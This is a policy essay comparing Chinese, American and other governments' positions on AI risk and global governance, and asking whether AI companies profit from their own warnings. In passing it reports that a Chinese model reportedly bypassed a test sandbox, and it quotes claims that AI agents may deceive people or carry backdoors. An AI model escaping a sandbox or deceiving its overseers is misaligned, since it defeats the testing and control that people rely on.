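Wang Yi, the foreign minister, gave a fuller version in March 2024, telling reporters that drivers should check the brakes before setting off, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024). He wanted AI to remain under human control at all times and to behave in ways people can explain and predict. He also wanted every country to take part in its development on equal terms and share fairly in the benefits, under rules set by a UN institution. Wang's metaphor assumes that development will go ahead after the checks, whereas Amodei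 is asking for development already under way to slow down.

Wang also attacked the policy of "small yard, high fence", a phrase American officials used for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. He said such fences cannot stop other countries from developing technology, but they break up supply chains and weaken humanity's ability to deal with risks. This is an early form of the effect claim. In 2024 Wang said that restrictions get in the way of managing AI together, and in 2026 Guo said the same of narratives. Wang's version is easier to defend, because a ban on selling chips directly affects the country that cannot buy them, while a narrative about a threat has an effect only if it changes someone's mind.

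In July 2025 China issued the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which asked for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", and Premier Li Qiang said that countries should agree on a global framework as soon as possible. China also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that month, so its plans no longer depended on the UN alone.

Xi Jinping expressed the same ideas in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the translation that MIRI quotes, he said that AI was advancing at a "staggering speed" and that countries must keep refining their measures "to forestall loss of control". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that he also asked authorities to watch the risks that arise within AI and those that follow from it. He announced three measures to help developing countries build up their own AI, according to the Chinese Foreign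 Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026* (2026). He also said that the rules for AI should be based on consensus.

Guo's answer on 15 September closely follows Xi's sentence, from the speed of AI to the need to prevent loss of control. TC260 also borrowed from Xi's speech in its principle on loss of control, which repeats his list of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Guo was therefore restating a policy that Xi had announced two months earlier, not hurriedly retreating from the remark about threat narratives.

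### Four beliefs that do not fit together easily

The official texts set out a fairly stable doctrine: AI could escape human control, development and security deserve equal weight, the UN should lead, and no small group of states or companies should monopolise the technology. Most of the difficulties come from trying to hold all four positions at once.

In its statement of principles, TC260 repeats the formula that development and security carry equal weight, and in the same sentence makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). The two can be reconciled if development comes first only within limits set for safety. But a regulator told to treat innovation as the first priority may set those limits loosely.

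Guo said that the UN should play the main part, but the framework's principle on international cooperation does not mention the UN. It names WAICO as a platform that countries should make full use of. China can support both, but it would have to choose between them if they proposed different rules.

The opposition to monopoly creates a harder problem. If frontier AI is dangerous in anyone's hands, more developers mean more chances of an accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that each frontier developer has an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year:

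chance of at least one accident = 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of developers

If each developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident, the chance that at least one of them does is about 6 per cent with three developers and about 33 per cent with twenty. A Chinese diplomat could answer that most countries want to use AI in hospitals and schools, not to train frontier models, and that secrecy raises each developer's risk because developers don't learn from each other's accidents. Those are reasonable arguments for wide access to AI, but they don't show that everyone should be free to build the most capable systems.

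The doctrine is still coherent enough to explain what happened in September. Someone who holds it can believe both that AI may escape control and that Amodei's plan, under which democracies slow down while keeping China further behind, would make that more likely. The state newspaper China Daily argued along these lines in an editorial quoted by CNA. It called the American executives' appeal a "coordinated play" and objected that a safety framework without China "is not quite global".

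### Where Beijing does disagree about the danger

Officials in Beijing have not said that the risk of extinction is small, but neither Guo's two answers nor the statements by Chinese leaders that MIRI collected give a probability or a date. CNA reports that Chinese policymakers mostly treat AI as powerful but governable, and expect standards, regulation and state oversight to contain the risks. This conflicts with the view of Coxon, who thinks the present pace of AI development may kill everyone.

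The Chinese government's disagreement with Amodei is smaller than a denial of the risks would be, because he also thinks people can manage the danger if they have time. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, an AI safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". The practical disagreement is about time. There is no need to slow down if standards and tests can keep up with the technology at full speed, but if Framework 3.0 is right that AI may be accelerating its own development, nobody knows whether the tests can keep up.

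Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of China's cyberspace regulator, told the state broadcaster CNR for its report on the framework that regular professional testing still had to be put in place. This testing would check for poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and assess how strong safety guardrails are.

### Why the words may have cost little

A sceptic can accept every quotation above and still doubt that the government is worried about AI. Talk of risk makes a government look responsible, and a non-binding text does not slow any company down. In a newspaper column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) notes that TC260 also published Framework 3.0 in English and thinks it was clearly aiming at Western readers. The framework came out ten days before Xi was to meet Trump. A worried government would have published such a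 text, but so might one that only wanted to appear worried. A document that is almost equally likely in both cases should hardly change anyone's view.

Industrial policy supports the same conclusion. Since early 2026 Beijing has pushed to bring AI into all industries, according to CNA. Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models. She also quotes Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the telecoms company Huawei, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that worry Americans. He said developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel those risks.

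Xu is a businessman and was not speaking for the government. If he meant it as a plan, it is a poor one, because a company that waits to feel the danger will already have built the dangerous system. Some Chinese systems have probably reached that point. Researchers say that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox in testing by Britain's AI Security Institute in August. The Chinese developer DeepSeek warns in a recent paper, co-written by its chief executive, that agents can behave in untrustworthy ways.

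The insistence on consensus also makes China's offer easier for it to make. If rules need the agreement of nearly every country, Beijing can support them for years without having to follow any. The same is true of Washington, or of any government that prefers the largest possible forum when it is in no hurry to adopt rules.

### Evidence that Beijing means it

MIRI is hopeful and sees in its collection of statements a lasting desire to coordinate. The memo's strongest evidence is that Xi, his premier, a vice premier and a UN ambassador all spoke of danger or asked for common rules, over three years and to different audiences. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. Since officials themselves warn of gray rhinos and runaway horses, they can hardly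 object to every alarming story about AI, which is another reason to think that Guo was mainly complaining about stories about China.

But MIRI wants governments to restrain AI together, and it chose statements for the memo that make this look possible. It left out Wang Yi's attack on American restrictions, for example. Five of the memo's twelve entries rely on statements by academics or by an association that academics lead. These scientists often give much stronger warnings than the government does. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term.

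The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, was founded in 2025. MIRI describes it as China's AI safety institute, the kind of body that Britain and other countries have set up to study and test advanced models. Its leaders include Yi, the governance scholar Xue Lan and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and has asked for attention to existential risks.

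Their appointment shows that people with these views are respectable in Beijing and gives foreign institutes somebody to talk to, but it doesn't show that CnAISDA can inspect a company's model or stop a release. MIRI cites only the association's description of itself and the opinions of its leaders, so CnAISDA may turn out to be a regulator's adviser or little more than a meeting place.

Binding rules are better evidence, because companies have to spend money to comply with them. In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, CNA reports. It requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse believes would be the first anywhere. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their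 chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules, so Beijing has shown that it can make an industry delay its products. But it has not slowed the development of the models themselves, which is what Amodei wants.

Signs of worry also appear in texts that are not obviously meant to please foreigners. On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in a government outlet that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model built for cybersecurity could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He had an obvious interest in making American AI sound threatening, but it would be odd for a government to order better defences against capabilities it thought American companies had made up.

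The Chinese leadership also has a selfish reason to take loss of control seriously. A party that wants to supervise what people read and organise does not want software that ignores instructions, whoever wrote it. Thorbecke thinks that Xi's interest in maintaining order leaves a narrowing window for cooperation on risk. That interest is a better reason to believe Xi than the speeches are, because it does not depend on his goodwill. It gives him a clearer reason to support rules that keep AI agents obedient inside China than to support a slowdown, which would also set China back in its competition with the United States.

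## Which other governments reject AI alarm, and on what grounds?

The United States government rejects warnings about AI more openly than the Chinese government. American officials speak of "so-called existential risk" and "speculative risks", while Chinese officials have avoided saying that the danger is small. American officials also oppose global AI governance and say that fear leads to it. China wants global governance, and Guo Jiakun said that threat narratives disrupt it. Russia, Brazil and several African governments complain about who controls AI but still describe it as dangerous.

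### American statements from Paris to New York

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance said that he had come to talk about the opportunity in AI, not about its safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. When a large company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, later made this commercial version of the motive claim against Anthropic by name.

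Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the argument at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. He rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control" over AI, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025), and said that "ideological fixations" on social equity, climate catastrophe and existential risk endangered progress. Earlier in the meeting, Yoshua Bengio had warned that AI might one day operate outside anyone's control and asked governments to plan for this even if the probability was small. Kratsios thanked him for the briefing but did not say why the risk was too small to plan for.

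In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump said his country would have nothing to do with what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). MeriTalk, an American news site about government technology, reports that he dismissed warnings that AI could "kill us all" and that robots could attack people. He said that America was ahead of China "by a lot" and that whoever wins in AI wins.

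Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026) reports that Trump, besides resisting international authority over AI, promised to oppose global taxes and rejected the idea of a global government. Someone who objects to any global government will object to global government of AI whether or not AI is dangerous, so better evidence of the danger might not change his mind.

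Trump also wants governments to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". He and his officials use "superintelligence" for the frontier AI that companies already make, while researchers use it for hypothetical systems.

Trump, who thinks the danger of AI is exaggerated, said he would not stifle a technology that many people believe could become bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Most warnings about AI also start from the premise that it will be powerful. Such a powerful technology could still be safe, but Trump would need a further reason to expect people to stay in control of it. In the remarks MeriTalk reports, he said only that the government would monitor AI and could use existing law enforcement powers.

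Kratsios returned to the Security Council the next day. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked the same meeting for international rules. The headline of Roytburg's (2026) Fortune report, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, contrasts their request with the president's speech. Kratsios said that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator" and praised "free people who refuse to be ruled by fear". *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, adds that Kratsios saw no reason to pause AI development.

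Amodei had asked for less than a global regulator. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify the results, and international reporting of serious accidents. States could do all of this by treaty, with each government enforcing the rules at home. Kratsios's objection to a regulator therefore does not address most of Amodei's proposals.

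### The argument Kratsios made in New Delhi

Kratsios gave the fullest American case against AI alarm at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, in a speech the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He argued that too many international forums keep up "a general atmosphere of fear", and that policy then focuses on safety and speculative risks when it should focus on opportunities. In his view, this holds back competition, entrenches the companies that already lead the market, and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also argued that officials use the risks as "excuses for bureaucratic management and centralization", and that the central control they set up could become tyrannical.

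His example of a fearful forum was the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It first met in July, more than four months after the speech, so he can only have been judging its launch and preparations.

Calling a risk speculative does not settle whether to guard against it. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. If a rule has no other benefits, it is worth its cost when:

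reduction in the chance of harm × cost of the harm > cost of the rule

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI disaster would cost the world $20 trillion and a testing rule would cost $50 billion. The rule is worth having if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.25 percentage points. Kratsios could answer that the main cost is the prosperity lost when AI arrives more slowly. If that loss is $5 trillion, the rule has to lower the chance of disaster by more than 25 percentage points, which few people would expect. The dispute is therefore about how likely the disaster is, how much a rule would reduce that likelihood and how much it would slow growth. Kratsios did not estimate any of these in New Delhi.

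Kratsios used nuclear power to illustrate the harm fear can do, saying that for decades people abandoned a technology that could have been the foundation of an age of abundance. Fear probably did prevent the generation of a good deal of clean electricity. But much of that fear followed the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so the history of nuclear power is also an argument for preventing the first big accident. Kratsios accepted something close to this later in the speech, when he named lack of trust as one of two main obstacles to the use of AI in America and said that earning trust required frameworks to safeguard the public interest.

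The point about incumbents is plausible, because a large company can spread the cost of complying with a rule over more customers than a small one. But Kratsios was also in New Delhi to promote the incumbents. He said that America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year, and invited other countries to import the "American AI stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and software. The American government was offering loans and technical volunteers to help.

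A country that took this advice would buy most of its AI from companies that already lead the market. Kratsios said that the buyer would own what the Americans built and could keep control of its data, and that a new programme would bring local companies into the American stack. Those terms might protect a country from depending too much on one supplier, but they do not make the market for frontier models more competitive.

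Kratsios's claim about developing countries fits badly with his own account of what holds them back. He named two extra barriers they face, the cost of AI infrastructure and a shortage of technical skill, and neither comes from talk about safety. International safety rules could add a third barrier if they were expensive to follow, but he gave no example of a country that had lost access to AI because of them.

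The fear of central control is the most serious part of Kratsios's case. An international body with enough power to stop a company from training a model would have great power over everyone who uses AI, and voters could not remove its leaders. Bengio also worries about concentrated power, and said in his September 2025 briefing that advanced AI could give a few companies, countries or individuals too much economic, political or military power. Kratsios would leave control with national governments, but that does not remove the problem in a country whose government is already tyrannical, or where one company has become more powerful than its regulators.

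### How the American and Chinese arguments differ

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What alarm does | Leads to global governance and central control, and slows the use of AI | Disrupts global AI governance |
| Whose interest it serves | Incumbent companies, and officials who want more control | Leading American AI companies, and Americans who want to contain China |
| Whether the danger is exaggerated | Yes, at least the existential risk | Officials have not said so |
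| What should follow | National rules, fast adoption, and exports of American AI | Common rules through the UN, and an end to restrictions on technology |

The Chinese accusation about motives comes from Global Times, not Guo, while the American one comes from a vice president and a White House adviser.

The two governments seem to predict opposite effects. If warnings lead to global governance, as Kratsios says, they cannot also prevent it. Both could still be partly right if Kratsios means warnings about runaway machines and Guo means warnings about China.

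Each government also recommends policies that serve its interests. The United States has the strongest AI companies, so it loses most from rules that slow them down and gains most when other countries buy quickly. China cannot freely buy the best American chips, and it can expect support from developing countries that also want better access to technology in a forum where every country has a say. *Are global controls needed for AI?*, an Irish Times article, describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, which is a weaker claim than saying China would accept inspectors in its laboratories.

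### What the United States does about AI risk

American policy is more cautious than its officials' speeches. Kratsios told the Security Council in 2026 that the government had worked with frontier laboratories to test new models, set up clearinghouses for fixing computer security weaknesses, and clarified how existing law applies to harmful uses. Testing models for dangerous capabilities suggests that officials do not consider the danger imaginary.

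On 29 September, a week after speaking at the UN, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies. The agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

The tests and the accord are both American arrangements, so they are consistent with the objection to global governance. They are less consistent with Trump's mockery of the warnings. If he thought fear of AI was groundless, he would have no obvious reason to want outside auditors, except perhaps to reassure the public.

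American officials also cooperate on safety with other governments. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Security Council that Britain's AI Security Institute works "hand in glove with the United States and the leading labs on AI safety" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Trump had meanwhile agreed to government talks with China, and the incident channel in those talks is a small piece of international AI governance in the ordinary sense.

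Kratsios's objection is narrower than that. Hürriyet Daily News reports that he accepted cooperation to share best practices but said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". The United States can leave an arrangement with Britain or China when it no longer likes the terms, but would find it harder to get rid of an international institution that other countries relied on.

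Kratsios has some evidence of such a drift. A year after the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, the secretary-general was asking for a multilateral framework with independent oversight. None of these bodies can give orders to an American company, but someone who opposes the final institution has reason to object before governments have invested in it.

But the same reasoning would apply to a true warning. If an AI system escaped its operators and caused great damage, governments would be more likely to ask for global rules, and Kratsios would dislike those rules just as much. His listeners therefore can't infer from his objection to global governance how dangerous AI is.

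### How the summits dropped the word "safety"

Like the American officials, other governments wanted to talk about something other than safety. The Bletchley Park meeting of 2023 was an "AI Safety Summit", but Paris held an "AI Action Summit" in 2025 and New Delhi an "AI Impact Summit" in 2026.

The summit agenda began to widen in Seoul in May 2024. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, told the Security Council in 2025 that the Seoul declaration aimed at safety, innovation and inclusion. France had chosen the word "action" for its summit before Trump returned to office, so American pressure cannot explain that change. The French representative told the same Council meeting that France had used the Paris summit to launch Current AI, an initiative to make AI serve the public interest. France wanted AI to be trustworthy, inclusive and environmentally sustainable. India organised its summit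 around people, planet and progress.

These are reasons for governments to discuss other subjects as well. A host government can add jobs, energy and public services to the programme without thinking that catastrophic risk is exaggerated, though each added subject leaves less time to discuss that risk.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which about sixty countries signed, including France, India and China. Their reasons were almost opposite. The United States wanted fewer rules, and Vance had used his speech at the summit to warn against excessive regulation. Britain wanted closer attention to some of the dangers, and said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

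Kratsios welcomed the new names in New Delhi but doubted that they were "much more than cosmetic". He had a point, because much of the safety work that began around Bletchley has continued. Bengio told the Security Council that more than 100 independent experts were working on the International AI Safety Report, with a mandate from thirty countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but the institute still tests frontier models for dangerous behaviour.

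Russia objects to the summits for a different reason. Its representative told the Council in 2025 that the meetings in Bletchley, Seoul and Paris were not inclusive and that their documents could not be the basis for common rules. He accused Western states of wanting to preserve their technological lead, and asked who would decide which uses of AI count as responsible. That question resembles Kratsios's worry about central control, except that the Russian government is worried about a small group of Western countries rather than international bodies.

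### Governments that accept the danger but have other priorities

Russia does not dismiss the warnings. According to the United Nations transcript of the meeting at which Kratsios spoke of "so-called existential risk", the Russian representative said that a race to outpace rivals in AI without making it safe for everyone could pose an existential risk to humanity's future. He also said that nobody fully understands the risks of AI. Russia wanted the UN to coordinate the response, but not through the Security Council, where it thought Western states had too many seats.

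By September 2026 Russia was putting more weight on national decisions. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on that month's Security Council meeting, the deputy Russian ambassador said that the first step in reducing the risks is to ensure human control over what AI does. He wanted each state to decide on those controls for itself, and dialogue between governments to be inclusive and based on consensus. Russia's demand for national control is close to the US position, but its diplomat started from the need to control AI rather than from Kratsios's view that people fear it too much.

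Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the General Assembly in 2026 that a handful of AI companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel, Xinhua reports. He said it would be an "unforgivable historical omission" not to address the regulation of AI and large technology companies. Lula may distrust the heads of AI companies as much as Vance does, but unlike Vance he wants more regulation.

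African governments have spoken mostly about access and dependence. Ahmed Attaf, Algeria's foreign minister, told the Security Council in 2025 that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. He said the continent did not want to become a "lab rat" for new technologies, especially military ones. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of digital colonialism. Sierra Leone's foreign minister recalled that European ships had carried Africans into slavery and that gunpowder had later killed many more, and said the subject was visceral for Africans.

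They asked for rules as well as access. Mohamud asked for clear global standards on the responsible use of AI, and Attaf for clear rules on its military use. Sierra Leone's foreign minister called for a global governance framework, saying that a few countries and private companies would otherwise hold immense power over everyone else. Pakistan's defence minister said that AI must not become a tool of technological monopoly, and that the UN should provide the legitimacy for governing it.

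Five months after these speeches, Kratsios told developing countries that global governance would hold them back, even though their own representatives had asked for it. The representatives might be mistaken about their countries' interests, and diplomats often support UN processes out of habit. But if safety rules were the main thing keeping these countries out of the AI economy, somebody would probably have complained about them. Attaf complained instead about poor internet coverage and Africa's lack of data centres.

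The risks these governments described were mostly disinformation, cyberattacks and weapons that choose their own targets, which are closer to ordinary politics than to Jacob Coxon's warning of extinction. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, said AI was not intelligent, because it hallucinates all the time, and she feared what would happen when armies connected such a system to their weapons. So a person can doubt that machines will soon outthink people and still consider AI very dangerous.

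Lee accepted the warnings, and said in 2025 that if AI does threaten humanity, it will probably be because countries failed to agree on common rules. But he rejected attempts to reverse technological progress, comparing them to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines in the early nineteenth century. Amodei's pacing proposal would slow progress without reversing it, so Lee's comparison does not quite apply to it. In 2026 Lee gave more attention to inequality, and promised that South Korea would set up a global AI hub to spread the benefits of AI.

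France wants both to compete in AI and to restrain it. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly in 2026 that a global race in frontier models was already under way and that France meant to take part. He also wanted countries to be able to audit the models themselves, so they would not have to depend on a few private companies. The next day his foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Security Council that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. That is close to what Amodei asked for. If French developers began to move faster than the auditors, France would have to choose between competing and restraining AI.

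Britain went furthest in accepting the warnings. Miliband said the founders of the technology had come to the Council with a stark warning and that governments could not ignore them, "because they are right". He wanted thorough testing of frontier models and more government access to what the companies are doing. Gold (2026) calls the White House and its allies "lonely" in wanting AI development to speed up without ground rules from governments, in a Semafor column titled *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*. The speeches at the two UN meetings support her view, though Macron's remarks on the race suggest some leaders who ask for rules also want to go fast.

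### António Guterres's answer

UN Secretary-General António Guterres disagrees with the American officials about both the danger and the remedy. At the New Delhi summit, the day before Kratsios spoke, he said that AI "must belong to everyone" and that a handful of countries or a few billionaires should not decide its future, according to The Telegraph India. In 2025 he told the Security Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" and asked for a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that kill without human control.

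In September 2026, Guterres urged world leaders at the General Assembly to regulate AI through a multilateral risk management framework with independent oversight. "The danger is technology without accountability," he said. *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026) describes the speech as his final address to the Assembly. Qazinform reports that Guterres counts runaway AI among the existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

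Kratsios sees nuclear power as a technology that fear held back. Guterres, by contrast, told the Council in 2025 that the world had dealt with dangerous technologies before, from nuclear arms control to aviation safety, by agreeing on rules and building institutions.

Aviation is a more direct reply to Kratsios than arms control is. International safety standards did not stop people from flying, and probably made them more willing to do so. But aviation rules grew out of long experience with crashes that investigators could study one at a time. Regulators of frontier AI have much less experience, and if the gravest warnings are right, they could not wait for the worst accident to learn from it.

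Guterres also wants every country to take part in discussions of the rules, and he wants money for training and computing power so that poorer countries can use AI and help shape it. Kratsios offers developing countries financing too, but through American agencies and for American technology.

The secretary-general has an institutional interest too, because a danger that needs global rules gives the UN more to do. Kratsios would call that an example of fear serving bureaucrats. But governments that distrust the secretary-general's motives can still read the scientific panel's published findings.

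## Do warnings about AI serve the companies that issue them?

Companies usually play down the dangers of what they sell. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives tobacco and energy companies as examples. Anyone who thinks that AI companies profit from talk of catastrophe therefore has to explain how. The best-known explanation, that large companies spread fear to get strict rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow, is one of the weakest, because most large AI companies have lobbied against strict rules when legislators proposed them.

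### How a company could profit from fear of its own product

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that talk of existential risk brings AI companies publicity, recruits, investment and influence over policy, even if the risk is real. They do not say that the warnings are false, and they want to reconcile researchers who worry about extinction with researchers who worry about bias and surveillance.

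The most obvious benefit is publicity. Warning that an AI system might end the world implies that it is very powerful, and customers pay for powerful systems. The warning may also attract engineers who want to do important work.

Rules can help a large company because much of the cost of following them is the same for companies of any size. If a rule cost every developer $50 million a year in tests and paperwork, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.25% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half and probably close. Economists call this *raising rivals' costs*.

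Some rules would be hard on open-weight models whatever the size of the developer. Suppose a rule required developers to watch for abuse and withdraw a model if something went wrong. A company that runs its model on its own computers can do both, but a developer that has let everyone download its model can do neither, so the rule would amount to a ban on open-weight models. Several of the strongest of these are Chinese. Qi quotes JPMorgan analysts, who wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had come close to the best American models while being free to download and much cheaper to run. American companies that charge for access would gain if such models disappeared.

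Fear of the future may also draw attention away from present harms that companies could have to pay for. Bristow and colleagues mention copyright, surveillance and underpaid workers. A debate about superintelligence costs a company very little compared with what it could lose this year in a lawsuit over training data.

But warnings have commercial costs too:

gain from a warning = extra sales and investment + business taken from rivals − own cost of the rules − business lost to public fear

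Warnings about AI may do substantial harm to the business of the companies that issue them. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that one critic, Baker, blamed Amodei for feeding the public's very negative view of AI, which had contributed to opposition to new data centres. Baker worried that this was making business difficult for AI companies. If he is right, the warnings work poorly as advertising, and anyone who claims that Amodei issues them for profit must show that their other benefits outweigh this harm.

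### From the critics of 2023 to David Sacks

The accusation spread in 2023, after company heads and scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That June, *Nature* published an editorial asking people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Nature*'s editors used "fearmongering" three years before the word appeared in English versions of Guo Jiakun's remark.

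Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social harms of AI, called the talk of extinction a diversion and noted that some of the people warning about AI had also invested heavily in it. In October Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's deep-learning research team, said that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.

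Gebru and LeCun agreed about the motive but wanted different remedies. Gebru complained that companies were escaping regulation of the harm they already do. LeCun feared regulation that would restrict open models, which his employer was then giving away. Companies could perhaps use the same warning both to avoid rules and to obtain them, but those aims would lead them to lobby in opposite directions.

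David Sacks brought the charge into official American rhetoric on 14 October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had called AI a "real and mysterious creature" in a post on X, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment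 to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei promised to speak honestly about both risks and benefits. A dishonest company would make the same promise, so it is not evidence that Anthropic is honest.

Fortune reports that Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026. He said Anthropic wants rules that only it can easily follow, so that start-ups and open-source models drop out of the market.

The experts Qi interviewed for Global Times a month later made a similar accusation but thought the companies were acting out of weakness. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the slowdown a "packaged narrative" that protects capital. In his view, it gives AI companies a face-saving excuse because their huge investments have not given them an overwhelming lead. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said that a leading company that finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow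 down.

Li describes a way to profit that does not depend on start-ups. If two companies each spend $50 billion a year to keep up with each other and their market shares hardly change, both would be richer after a truce, but competition law would ordinarily stop them from agreeing to one. *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (Zhou, 2026), a commentary in the newsletter China Tech Bite, says that Amodei asked for narrow exemptions from that law so that companies could discuss safety.

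The companies also have a commercial reason to want limits on Chinese developers, because a truce would help them little if cheaper competitors outside it used the time to catch up. But a sincere plan to slow down would need the same limits and exemptions, so the request for exemptions is consistent with either a commercial motive or a sincere one.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

People who warn sincerely and people who warn for profit may support the same law. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South. Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, explains that bootleggers wanted the ban because legal drink competed with the untaxed liquor they sold. Baptists wanted it because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. The bootleggers' financial interest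 alone might not have persuaded a legislature, but the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban.

Yandle was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission when he wrote the article, he later recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. His theory came from watching companies ask for regulation. *Bootleggers and Baptists* mentions the weavers of thirteenth-century London, who obtained a clause in Magna Carta that set requirements for all cloth woven in the realm. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), Yandle says that industry and labour want protection "from competition, from technological change, and from losses", and that a careful rule can provide it while citizens think the rule serves only the public.

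The R Street Institute, an American think tank, applies the model to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists, many of them "undoubtedly sincere", and the incumbent AI companies as the bootleggers. It thinks the incumbents have reason to want protection, because the lead in generative AI has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. The institute recommends private governance, in which insurers and standards bodies compete to certify AI systems.

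Under the model, a critic need not accuse anyone of lying. Nor can a critic establish a company's motive just by showing that it would benefit from a rule it supports. A seat belt maker would benefit from a rule requiring seat belts, but that alone wouldn't show why it supported the rule. The R Street Institute's argument also doesn't depend on the danger being exaggerated, since the institute makes its case "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks".

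Yandle treated the two groups as separate, but in AI one person can belong to both. Amodei may believe that frontier models could escape control and also know that his company would do well under the rules he proposes. The R Street Institute allows that industry members sometimes share the advocates' concerns. A sincere executive may still choose the safety rules that cost his company least.

The model applies equally to opponents of regulation. Some libertarians sincerely distrust central control, and some companies would lose money if they had to test their products. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term for cases where an industry complains of capture to avoid regulation.

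### What the companies asked legislators for

If a company warned about AI to get costly rules that would ruin its rivals, it would lobby for those rules in private as well as in public. A company that believed its own warnings would do the same, at least for rules it expected to work. Lobbying for weak rules would therefore count against both explanations and suggest that the company mainly wants to look responsible.

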